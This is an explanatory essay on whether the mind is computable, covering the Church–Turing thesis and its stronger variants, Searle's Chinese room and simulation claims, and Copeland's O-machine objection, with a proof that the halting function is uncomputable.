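# Is the mind computable? Searle, the strong Church–Turing thesis and computationalism

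## Five claims that are easily confused

Whether the mind is computable is a question for both the philosophy of mind and computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step methods can and cannot calculate. Computability theory took its present form in 1936, when the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently replaced the vague notion of calculating by rote with exact ones. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that anything that can be calculated by rote is computable in their exact senses. Philosophers and psychologists have since applied the thesis to larger questions, such as whether the brain is a kind of computer and whether a computer that reproduced what a brain does would think.

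In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the American philosopher John Searle asked whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a computer program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. He answered no to the second question, because someone could run a program for understanding Chinese without understanding Chinese. He answered yes to the third, and thought this followed trivially from "Church's thesis", which he took to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything with "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps". Critics, notably the philosopher and logician Jack Copeland, reply that Church and Turing proposed no such thing. Their thesis concerns what a person can work out with pencil and paper, and nothing about brains follows from it. Judging this dispute requires separating five claims, of which the Church–Turing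 thesis is the most modest.

### Calculating by rote

The thesis is about effective methods, where "effective" is a technical term. Copeland gives the usual definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997; current text from December 2023). An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without error, produces the desired result in a finite number of steps. A human being can, at least in principle, carry it out using only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

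Long division is an effective method, and so is the truth-table test. The test checks every combination of truth and falsity of a formula's component sentences to determine whether the formula, in elementary logic, is true in all of them. A formula with thirty components needs 2<sup>30</sup> rows, a little over a billion, so in practice nobody would finish. The method is still effective, because the definition ignores limits on a person's patience, lifespan and supply of paper.

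Logicians also use "mechanical" as a synonym for "effective", which can be confusing because in the ordinary sense a mechanical procedure is one that a machine carries out. In the technical sense, it is one that a clerk could carry out by rote. Whether a machine can carry out a procedure that is not mechanical is, as Copeland remarks, a real question in the technical sense. In the ordinary sense, the answer is obviously no.

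Turing based his 1936 model of computation on human computers, people whose job was to do calculations. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square along the tape, and change state. For example, a machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes using two instructions: on a stroke, move one square to the right; on a blank, print a stroke and stop. If it starts at the left end of three strokes, it leaves four. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the instructions for any other Turing machine from its own tape and carries them out. An ordinary digital computer with unlimited memory and time would be equivalent to it.

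Turing machines cannot compute everything. One can put all possible Turing-machine programs in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that no numbered list can include every real number. Some real numbers therefore have digits that no Turing machine can generate. The standard example of a function that no Turing machine can compute is the halting function, whose value for the number *n* is 1 if the *n*th Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever.

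### Functions, algorithms and implementations

In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Squaring, for example, pairs 4 with 16 and 25 with 625. An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output, and one function can have many algorithms. One can square 25 by long multiplication or by adding the first twenty-five odd numbers. Implementation is the relation between a program and a physical system that runs it. In Searle's example, a person and a digital computer can implement the same algorithm for long division, though only the person does so consciously.

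The Church–Turing thesis is only about functions. The computer scientists Boker and Dershowitz word it as a claim about "the results of every effective computation". Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, explain this restriction using the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, in which every cell changes at the same moment. A Turing machine can alter only one square per step, so it cannot update all the cells at once. It can work through them one after another and arrive at the same grid, computing the same function by a different algorithm. The thesis therefore doesn't settle how people do what they do, which is what psychologists mostly want to know.

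### The five claims side by side

| Claim | Content | Where support could come from | What it does not entail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | A Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method | Analysis of human rote calculation, together with mathematical results | Any of the other four claims |
| Maximality thesis | A Turing machine can compute every function that any machine can generate | Physics | The simulation thesis, computationalism, strong AI |
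| Simulation thesis | A Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical or scientific description, the brain's included | Physics, and for the brain also neuroscience | Computationalism, strong AI |
| Computationalism | Computations in the brain explain mental capacities | Psychology and neuroscience | The maximality thesis, the simulation thesis, strong AI |
| Strong AI | Running the right program is by itself enough for having a mind | Philosophical argument about meaning and understanding | The maximality thesis, the simulation thesis, computationalism |

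### The evidence for the original thesis

The case for the Church–Turing thesis itself is very strong. In ninety years nobody has produced an accepted counterexample, which would be a function that people can calculate by rote but no Turing machine can compute. The other evidence is that several independent and very different definitions pick out exactly the same functions. Church worked with functions definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for repeated substitution, and with the recursive functions of arithmetic. Turing used his machines, and the American logician Emil Post imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking and erasing.

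The agreement among the definitions doesn't prove that they are correct, though. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all of them. An earlier definition would have been too narrow. In the 1920s one might have hoped that the calculable functions were just those now called primitive recursive, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that a person can calculate by rote.

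Turing's own argument answers the worry better because it starts from a person calculating by rote. Turing observed that such a person can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol, take in at most *B* squares of paper at a glance, shift attention at most *L* squares at a time, and alter one symbol at a time. The person's next step depends on the symbols in view and the person's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind need counting. A machine can do the same work if its scanner takes in *B* squares and moves up to *L* squares at once, and it has an internal state to match each state of mind. An ordinary Turing machine can also do this work, in more and smaller steps. So if Turing has described the person correctly, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by rote.

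Copeland argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a machine's settings can correspond to a person's states of mind, and that it hardly matters how rich those states are. If there are finitely many of them, and the person sees at most *B* squares at a time, a finite table can list what the person does in every case, and the machine can consult the table. Kurt Gödel raised a harder objection, that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. That may well be true of minds in general, but it is less clear how it would help someone who is following fixed instructions and may use no insight. Turing did not regard his own argument as a mathematical proof, since its premises rest on intuition, but some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have thought a proof possible.

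These premises are about human beings, which matters for the dispute about the brain. At one point Turing explicitly appealed to the limits of human memory. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, noted that the premise about altering one symbol at a time fails for a parallel machine that prints any number of symbols at once. Gandy did prove a similar result in 1980 for a large class of machines with discrete parts, but he had to add assumptions about physics, such as a maximum speed for signals, and he excluded analogue devices.

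The agreement among definitions also doesn't establish a limit on machines. Church, Post and Turing were all defining effective calculation, so their agreement is evidence about what a human calculator can do. Their definitions would have agreed even if some physical device could do more. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1980 that the various definitions all formulated the most general class of machines, and he took their equivalence to show that no machine could do more. Copeland calls this the "equivalence fallacy". The mistake is still easy to find. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* claims the thesis implies that a function no Turing machine can compute "is not computable by any mechanism whatsoever".

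### The "strong" Church–Turing thesis

Newell needed the maximality thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that any machine can generate. In Copeland's usage, a machine generates a function if one can set it up to take any input of the function, go through some process, and deliver the corresponding output. The thesis is false if "machine" covers whatever one can coherently describe. As Gandy pointed out, it fails in a Newtonian world with rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. The question is open if "machine" covers only what the actual laws of physics permit.

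Copeland considers calling this claim the strong Church–Turing thesis but decides against it, because it is so different from the thesis of 1936. Other writers use the label for different claims. The computer scientists Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner apply it to the belief that a Turing machine can do anything a computer can do. Goldin and Wegner (2004), in *The Origins of the Turing Thesis Myth*, treat that belief as a misreading of Turing. Wegner (2010), in *The Evolution of Computation*, dates it to the mid-1960s, when theorists began to regard the Turing machine as a complete model of problem solving, not just of calculating mathematical functions. Wegner's account is short and loose about dates (it dates the 1936 thesis to 1938), so the decade may be only roughly right. The belief he and Goldin attack is wider than the maximality thesis, because they count activities such as driving a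 car as computing. A driver keeps receiving new input from the surroundings, and it is not obvious that the driver is working out the value of any one function.

"Strong" readings of the Church–Turing thesis were in print by 1988 at the latest, when the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wrote of a "strong construal of Church's Thesis", on which Turing machines can carry out every well-defined computation. Copeland quoted the remark in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis, as an example of how far the name had drifted from its original meaning.

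Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson (1986), in *The Complexity of Analog Computation*, used "Strong Church's Thesis" for a different claim, that a digital computer can simulate any finite analogue computer *efficiently*. This means that the digital computer's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the resources the analogue device uses, including size and energy as well as time. Even their plain "Church's Thesis" is about analogue computers, which Church had not discussed. Computer scientists now usually call claims about speed the extended Church–Turing thesis. In Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if some device computes a function in time *T*(*n*) for inputs of size *n*, then a Turing machine can compute it in time *T*(*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> for some fixed *k*.

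Peter Shor's method for factoring whole numbers on a quantum computer may be a counterexample to the extended thesis, since it is far faster than any known method for an ordinary computer. Copeland and Shagrir report that computer scientists disagree about whether it is one. Shor's method does not affect the original Church–Turing thesis, which sets no time limit, because a Turing machine can factor any whole number given enough time. Since the one label covers claims that can be true or false independently, the names maximality thesis and simulation thesis are safer when the difference matters.

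### Simulating, computing and having a mind

Searle's argument about the brain requires the simulation thesis. To simulate a system is to calculate a description of how it behaves, exactly or to a chosen accuracy. The thesis, which Copeland assembles from similar statements by Searle and the philosopher Samuel Guttenplan, is that a Turing machine can simulate any system whose operations form a set of steps, or whose inputs and outputs stand in a mathematical relationship. If the thesis covers actual physical systems, its truth depends on the laws of physics, and the arguments of 1936 do not support it. Exact simulation looks doubtful for systems that vary continuously, because their quantities can take any real number as a value and a Turing machine can handle only the computable ones. Most careful versions therefore require only simulation to any desired accuracy. If every finite physical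 system can be simulated that accurately, the maximality thesis holds for physically possible machines. The converse fails, because many physical systems are not machines.

If the simulation thesis is true, a computer can calculate, in as much detail as anyone likes, how the pressure, temperature and wind in a storm will change. But nobody would explain the storm by saying that it computes. Searle himself holds that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense in which it can simulate weather systems or the New York stock market.

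Computationalism is the view that the brain, unlike the storm, computes, and that its computing explains how we see, speak and reason. Searle discusses a closely related view, that the brain is a digital computer, which he calls Cognitivism. In the best-known form of computationalism, the brain processes sentences in a "language of thought", the philosopher Jerry Fodor's phrase, according to their structure. Support for computationalism would have to come from psychology and neuroscience, for example from a match between the steps of a proposed algorithm and the time people take or the mistakes they make. Searle doubts that this is a plain empirical matter, because he doubts that what a physical system computes is a fact about its physics. Computationalism doesn't require the simulation thesis, since there may be uncomputable processes elsewhere in nature. It is even consistent with the brain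 computing, in some broad sense, functions that no Turing machine can.

Strong AI is the claim that implementing the right program is sufficient for a mind. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, asked whether a machine could think "just by virtue of implementing a computer program". Computationalism could be true and strong AI false. Searle describes people who think that mental processes are computations over sentences in the head, but who treat how those sentences get their meaning as a separate problem. Strong AI could also be true and computationalism false, if the right program would make a machine think but human brains think in some other way. Tests of behaviour cannot settle by themselves whether strong AI is true, because in Searle's imagined case the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's but there is no understanding, so the question depends mainly on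 arguments about what understanding is.

### Three readings of "mental processes are computable"

People often assert or deny that mental processes are computable without saying which of these claims they mean. One example of a mental process is a native English speaker judging whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence.

The sentence may mean that the speaker's input-output function is computable, so that some Turing machine would give the same verdict as the speaker on every string. This is a weak claim, because a person judges only finitely many strings in a lifetime, and any function with finitely many inputs can be computed by a machine that stores the complete list of answers. Even when a function has infinitely many inputs, we learn little about what produces its outputs from the fact that it is computable. For example, a simple formula gives the time a stone takes to fall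 from any height, but the stone does not compute anything as it falls.

It may mean that a Turing machine can simulate the process by calculating, moment by moment, what goes on in the speaker's brain. This requires much more than matching the speaker's verdicts, but it still makes the brain computable only in the sense that the storm is.

Or it may mean that the process is itself a computation. The speaker would then reach the verdict by implementing some algorithm, and a psychologist who found the algorithm would have explained the judgement. This is computationalism applied to one capacity, and showing that the function is computable or that the process can be simulated is not enough to establish it. Searle accepted that brain processes are computable in the sense that a Turing machine can simulate them, but he spent most of his 1990 lecture attacking the idea that they are computations.

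## Searle: the brain can be simulated, but a program does not understand

Searle developed his case against thinking programs in reply to software that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote in the late 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Anyone who hears this will say that he did not eat the hamburger, although nobody told them so. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer because the programmers had supplied a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in artificial intelligence concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how human beings understand stories.

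In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called the view behind both conclusions strong AI, adding that Schank himself need not hold it. By contrast, he had no objection to weak AI, the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating psychological hypotheses exactly and testing them.

### The Chinese room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. So he imagines doing the computer's job himself, alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese.

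People outside pass him a large batch of Chinese writing. Then they pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes, so he can follow them without knowing what any character means. A third batch arrives with more rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes in that batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.

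The same people also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time he follows the rules and the programmers write them so well that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. To a reader outside, they look as competent as his English answers. But Searle knows that the English story is about a man and a hamburger, while all he knows about the Chinese one is which squiggles go with which.

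Searle uses the case against both claims of strong AI, with different degrees of confidence. He has the inputs, the outputs and the program, but understands nothing of the Chinese stories. Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand them either. Since the program can run without understanding, it cannot fully explain understanding. Searle concedes that something like it might be part of the explanation, because he has not demonstrated that his understanding of English involves no such symbol manipulation. He calls this an empirical possibility, but says nobody has given him any reason to believe it.

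Searle's argument does not depend on Schank's programs being simple. He holds that a human being could follow any formal rules put into a computer without understanding anything. In effect he takes the role of one of Turing's human computers. Turing had imagined a similar case in 1948, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who carries out the instructions by hand and need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols relate to chess. Searle's generalisation from one program to all programs needs only the converse of the Church–Turing thesis, that a person with enough time and paper can work through whatever a Turing machine can. This is much easier to accept than the thesis itself, because a Turing machine's instructions are already exact enough to follow by rote.

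Some of Searle's critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He claims that the programmed computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German. Searle thinks we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. The door lacks intentionality, the philosopher's term for the way a belief or a desire is about something.

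### The argument in numbered premises

The room is an example, and an example needs an argument to connect it with minds in general. In *Scientific American* in January 1990, Searle supplied one. With his wording slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Computer programs are formal, that is, syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
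4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Premise 1 is that a program is a set of rules for handling symbols, which the rules identify by form alone. It doesn't matter what the symbols are made of. Searle says one could in principle build a computer from old beer cans, connected by wires and powered by windmills. Nor does it matter what the symbols stand for, because the rules never refer to their meaning.

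Premise 2 is supposed to be obvious. When someone thinks about the last presidential election, words may go through their mind, but the words are about the election only because the person attaches meanings to them. Searle attaches no meanings to Chinese characters, so to him they are not about anything.

Searle's argument depends most on premise 3, which he supports in two ways that are in tension. He calls it a logical truth, true "by definition" at one level, but he also says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, and something true by definition needs no demonstration. However, the definition concerns symbols considered apart from everything else, while strong AI is a claim about symbols in a working system, where each step causes the next. The definition doesn't obviously settle whether such a system as a whole can understand anything. The room is meant to be an example of one that runs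 the program and understands nothing. This fits the usual interpretation, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, that the thought experiment is meant to support premise 3.

Searle also imagines that the man in the room gets bored and treats the characters as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking in through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. If shuffling the symbols were enough to produce meaning, it would be unclear which meaning it produced. Searle thinks there is no limit to the interpretations one could assign, because the symbols have no meaning of their own. This is convincing for a few characters, but it is less clear that a program able to converse on any subject would allow a chess reading that made sense of everything it printed.

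A shorter argument doesn't mention syntax or semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it roughly as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Since strong AI makes a claim about every system that runs the program, a single exception refutes it. The weak point is the assumption that any understanding would have to be Searle's. The most common reply is that he is only one part of a larger system that does understand.

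### What brains have and programs lack

Searle holds that machines can think, though people often take him to have argued the opposite. Human beings are biological machines, and they think. He says an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think too, because anyone who exactly duplicated the causes would duplicate the effects. Thought might even be possible with a different chemistry, and perhaps there are Martians who think with brains made of other stuff. He compares this to the question whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll, which only investigation can answer. Ten years later he took the same view of silicon chips and vacuum tubes, writing that a thinking machine made from them might turn out to be impossible, but that nobody yet knew.

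Searle denies that anything could think solely by virtue of running the right program. He defines strong AI as the claim that any system with the right program must think, whatever it is made of, because there is nothing more to thinking than running that program. This is a stronger claim than that a suitably programmed computer might think.

So something besides the program must matter in our own case, and Searle thinks it is biology. He adds a fourth premise to the three above, that brains cause minds. He infers that any other system capable of causing minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains, and that neither a brain nor an artificial brain could produce a mind just by running a program. Equivalent powers can work on different principles. An electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but it produces that power differently.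 Read this way, the requirement is nearly empty, since it amounts to saying only that whatever produces a mind must be able to produce one. Searle himself called it a trivial consequence in 1980. His substantial claim is that a program alone cannot produce a mind.

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls his positive view biological naturalism. Processes in the brain cause mental phenomena, which are also features of the brain and as much a part of our natural history as digestion. In his best worked example, a peptide called angiotensin II sets off certain neurons in the hypothalamus, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. A full account would also have to explain why that firing feels like anything and which properties of the neurons matter. Searle admits that scientists know little about how brains produce mental states, so he has no test for whether a particular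 silicon device has the powers needed to produce them.

### Simulating and duplicating

A computer could presumably simulate the firing of those neurons. Searle accepts this, but insists that simulating something does not duplicate it. He points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or one of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He later adds that a car can't run on a simulation of burning petrol, and that a program that simulates digestion won't digest a pizza. In the same way, a computer might simulate the action of peptides in the hypothalamus "down to the last synapse" without becoming thirsty.

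Searle compares simulating the brain to simulating the weather or the New York stock market. A computer can calculate tomorrow's rainfall without making anything wet, and it can calculate share prices without trading any shares. In each case, the output describes the thing but doesn't have its effects.

One might object that the examples are one-sided, since a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill does arrive at the total. If understanding is more like adding than like digesting, a good enough simulation of it might be real understanding. Searle considers a version of this objection, which holds that the brain differs from fires and rainstorms because it processes information, so a program that processed the same information in the same way would be doing what the brain does.

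Searle answers that "information processing" is ambiguous. A person who works out that two plus two is four knows that "4" means four. If processing information requires that sort of knowledge, a programmed computer doesn't do it, because it only manipulates symbols. If no such knowledge is required, computers process information, but so do typewriters, stomachs and hurricanes, provided someone chooses to describe them as taking in information and giving it out. Either way, Searle says, information processing is not a special likeness between the computer and the brain.

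Defenders of strong AI dispute Searle's claim that the computer doesn't know what "4" means, and he has to return to the Chinese room to support it. His examples of simulated fires and rainstorms show that a simulation need not share the powers of what it simulates, but he needs the Chinese room to show that understanding is one of the things a simulation leaves out.

In his 1990 lecture, Searle also argued that even a very accurate simulation of a mental capacity would not by itself show that the brain has that capacity because it runs the same program. He was writing on a word processor, which simulated a typewriter better than any AI program he knew of simulated the brain, yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs.

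### Three questions and three answers

Searle gave the lecture as his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles on March 30, 1990. He began by separating three questions and, for each, naming the view that the answer is yes.

| Question | View that answers yes | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the brain a digital computer? | Cognitivism | The question is ill defined |
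| Is the mind a computer program? | Strong AI | No |
| Can a digital computer simulate the operations of the brain? | Weak AI | Yes |

In 1980, "weak AI" meant the view that computers are useful for studying the mind. Here it means the view that computers can simulate brain processes and mental processes. This is a much stronger claim, since a model can be useful without being a full simulation, as when an economic model helps an economist who has no hope of simulating the whole economy.

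The Chinese room argument settles whether the mind is a program, but not whether the brain is a digital computer. The brain might still compute over a language of thought whose meanings come from something other than the computation. Searle thought a fairly large number of people held a view like this, and he devoted the rest of the lecture to it.

Searle changed his mind about whether the brain is a digital computer, or at least about how to put it. In 1980 he wrote that of course it is, since everything is. In January 1990 he said that brains are trivially computers, because anything a computer can simulate can also count as one under some description. By March he thought the question no better defined than whether the brain is an abacus or a book. He put the point most clearly in 1992, when he separated two questions. The first is whether someone could interpret what the brain does as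 a computation. The answer is trivially yes, since the same is true of any object. The second is whether brain processes are computations even if nobody interprets them that way. The answer is trivially no, since for Searle only a conscious agent who computes deliberately computes in that sense. Both answers depend on his claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. The "of course" of 1980 was therefore less of a concession than it looks, since he was agreeing only that the brain is a computer in the sense that a stomach or any other object is.

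### The passage about Church's thesis

Searle spends much less time on whether a computer can simulate the brain. He gives it a single paragraph, which has become the most disputed one in the lecture. Searle first says how he understands the question. Is there some description of the brain such that, under that description, one could do a computational simulation of its operations? He then appeals to Church's thesis and says that a yes "follows trivially". Written out in full, the argument seems to be:

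1. A digital computer can simulate anything that has "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps" (Church's thesis, as Searle states it).
2. Under some description, the operations of the brain have a precise enough characterization as a set of steps.
3. Therefore, under some description, a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain.

Searle does not state premise 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. How plausible it is depends on what counts as "some description". A record of whether a person is asleep or awake at each hour describes something the brain does as a set of steps, and any computer could reproduce it. If such a record is enough, the conclusion is true but trivial. The comparison with weather systems suggests that Searle has a much more detailed description in mind, one from which we could calculate how the brain's activity will develop. On that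 reading, premise 2 is a substantive claim about brains. Its best support would be that the brain is a physical system and that scientists already simulate many physical systems.

Copeland's objection, by contrast, is to premise 1, which he says is not Church's thesis at all.

Searle kept the passage almost word for word when he reworked the lecture as a chapter of his 1992 book. The main change was to his confidence. In the lecture the answer had seemed to him "equally obviously" yes, and in the book it was "equally demonstrably" yes.

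### Long division

A page or two after the disputed paragraph, Searle uses the same thesis again, this time to describe what a person does. He tries to state the case for cognitivism as strongly as he can, in what he calls the "Primal Story". He begins by combining the Church–Turing thesis with Turing's result about the universal machine, and concludes that a universal Turing machine can implement any algorithm.

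Searle's example is long division. To divide 94 by 4, a person sees that 4 goes into 9 twice, writes 2, subtracts 8 from 9 to leave 1, and brings down the 4 to make 14. Since 4 goes into 14 three times, the person then writes 3 and subtracts 12, leaving a remainder of 2. The digits on the paper and the rules determine each step. Searle says it follows from the thesis that a universal Turing machine can do anything a human being can do algorithmically.

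The thesis is about cases like this, in which a person gets a result by following exact instructions. Strictly, it implies only that a program can produce the same quotient and remainder, not that it can follow the same steps, but a programmer can easily write a program that uses the method taught in schools.

Next in the Primal Story, Searle has the cognitivist say, more cautiously, that it "seems reasonable to suppose" that many other brain processes that we are not conscious of are also computational. Searle rightly doesn't have the cognitivist deduce this from the Church–Turing thesis, which doesn't specify which brain processes are algorithms. The paragraph about simulating the brain lacks this caution. The steps in long division are instructions that someone follows, whereas the "steps" in the brain's operations are stages of a process that someone might describe but nobody need be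 following.

Although Searle tells the Primal Story on behalf of his opponents, he accepts the part about long division. Later in the lecture he says that a person doing a calculation consciously follows the rules, and that this explains what the person writes down. He considers this the one clear case in which a program intrinsic to the system explains its behaviour. A desktop computer doing the same calculation only behaves as if it were following rules.

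Searle holds that a computer can simulate the brain but denies that the mind is a program, so he takes these to be different claims. His arguments for the two positions are also separate. None of the premises of the Chinese room argument concerns Church's thesis or the possibility of simulating a brain, so he could withdraw the disputed paragraph without weakening his case against strong AI. Even if the paragraph is right and some future computer could simulate a Chinese speaker's brain in every detail, Searle would still say that the computer understood no Chinese.

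## Copeland: Church's thesis does not show that the brain can be simulated

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* (1998), Copeland objects to one sentence in Searle's lecture, in which Searle takes Church's thesis to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything with "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps". Copeland replies that this claim is false and is not Church's thesis, which concerns only steps that a person can carry out by rote with paper and pencil. Searle's version covers steps of any kind, including the stages of a storm, the operations of a machine or the firings of neurons.

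Copeland points out that a machine might have a basic operation that no unaided person can perform. Similarly, a process might go through exactly described steps that no clerk could reproduce on paper. Copeland needs only one coherent description of something that proceeds by exact steps and that no Turing machine can simulate to refute Searle's version of the thesis, and he found one in Turing's work.

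### Turing's O-machines

Turing described O-machines in his doctoral thesis, which he wrote at Princeton in 1938 under Church's supervision and published in 1939. An O-machine has all the basic operations of an ordinary Turing machine and at least one more, which returns the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute. Turing called the component that performs the extra operation an oracle, and deliberately left open how it works.

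To consult the oracle, the machine writes its question on the tape as a string of symbols, with a special marker at each end. The program puts the machine into a "call" state. The oracle takes the string and puts the machine into one of two other states, which stand for the answers 1 and 0, and the program continues from there. The machine is otherwise ordinary. It has a finite program, stored on its tape, and carries out one instruction at a time.

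Copeland's main example is an O-machine whose oracle returns the values of the halting function. Such a machine could settle questions that no effective method can settle. In 1936 Church and Turing showed that no Turing machine can determine, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is provable. A Turing machine can generate proofs one after another and stop if it reaches a proof of the formula. But if there is no proof, the search goes on for ever without establishing that there is none. Instead of running the search, the O-machine writes down the program for it and queries the oracle, which returns in one step whether that program would ever stop.

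### Why no Turing machine can compute the halting function

This proof uses a halting function with two inputs. Let *H*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the *x*th Turing machine eventually stops when it starts with the number *y* on its tape, and 0 if it runs for ever. Suppose that some Turing machine computes *H*.

1. We could then build a machine *D* that does the following. Given a number *x*, it works out *H*(*x*, *x*), which tells it whether the *x*th machine stops when given its own number. If the value is 1, *D* goes into an endless loop. If the value is 0, *D* stops.
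2. *D* is itself a Turing machine, since it only adds a loop to the machine for *H*. It therefore has a number in the list of Turing machines. Call this number *d*.
3. Now give *D* the number *d*. If *D* stops, then *H*(*d*, *d*) is 1, and *D* should have gone into its loop. If *D* does not stop, then *H*(*d*, *d*) is 0, and *D* should have stopped.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no Turing machine computes *H*. The one-input version, which concerns machines that start on a blank tape, is also uncomputable. For any *x* and *y* there is a machine that writes *y* on a blank tape and then behaves like the *x*th machine, so a Turing machine that computed the one-input function could also compute *H*.

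An O-machine avoids the contradiction because a version of *D* that consults an oracle is not an ordinary Turing machine, so it has no number in the list that *H* covers. O-machines with this oracle have their own halting function, and by the same reasoning none of them can compute it. In 1998 Copeland credited the halting function to Turing, but his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now traces the halting problem to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s.

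The counting argument that shows that some real numbers are uncomputable also shows that most functions are uncomputable. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be put in a numbered list, but the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number cannot. Given any list of these functions, *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>, *f*<sub>3</sub> and so on, define a new function *g* by *g*(*n*) = 1 − *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*n*). It differs from *f*<sub>1</sub> at the number 1, from *f*<sub>2</sub> at the number 2, and from every other function on the list in the same way, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more functions than programs to compute them.

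Copeland infers that there are many lawlike regularities that a physical process could exhibit but a Turing machine could not reproduce. The inference is correct, but it is a weaker objection to Searle than it may seem. Searle's claim is about things that someone can characterise precisely, and a characterisation is a finite string of symbols too. Most of the functions in the counting argument have no finite description, so nobody could state a law that used them. The halting function is a better counterexample because it can be defined in one sentence and has a definite value for every input.

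### The argument against Searle's version

With the halting function in place, Copeland's argument is short:

1. A Turing machine can simulate anything that has a precise enough characterisation as a set of steps (Searle's version of the thesis).
2. The O-machine with the halting oracle has such a characterisation, namely its program.
3. Therefore a Turing machine can simulate this O-machine.
4. A Turing machine that simulated it would compute the halting function.
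5. No Turing machine can compute the halting function.

Since premises 2, 4 and 5 are true, Searle's version is false. The argument does not require that anyone could build an O-machine. Searle said his conclusion "follows trivially" from Church's thesis, which he lists in the same lecture among "mathematical results". Such a claim has to hold for conceivable processes as well as real ones. If he restricted his version to processes that actually occur, the counterexample would fail unless nature contains something like an oracle. The restricted version may well be true, but that depends on the laws of physics, so it does not follow trivially from anything Church or Turing established.

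A defender of Searle might attack premise 2 instead. "Consult the oracle" hardly looks like a precise step, since it doesn't tell us how to find the answer. Copeland's account of Turing machines suggests a reply. Turing did not explain in 1936 how the scanner identifies a symbol, either. The basic operations of both kinds of machine are black boxes, meaning that we are told exactly what each one does but not how it does it. Any of us can identify a symbol, whereas nobody can do what the oracle does, but a defender who relies on this difference in human abilities has gone back to the real thesis, which is about what a human clerk can do.

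### Five hypotheses about the brain

If Searle's version were true, anyone who thought that science could describe the brain in exact steps would have to accept that a Turing machine can simulate it. Without Searle's version, more positions are possible. Copeland starts from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's list of three and adds the last two here.

| Hypothesis | Can a Turing machine simulate the brain's cognitive activity? | Is the brain a computing machine? |
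|---|---|---|
| 1. The brain is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A Turing machine can simulate the brain perfectly, but the brain is not a computing machine | Yes | No |
| 3. No computing machine can simulate all of the brain's cognitive activity | No | No |
| 4. The brain is an O-machine | No | Yes |
| 5. An O-machine can simulate the brain's cognitive activity perfectly and a Turing machine cannot, but the brain is not an O-machine | No | No |

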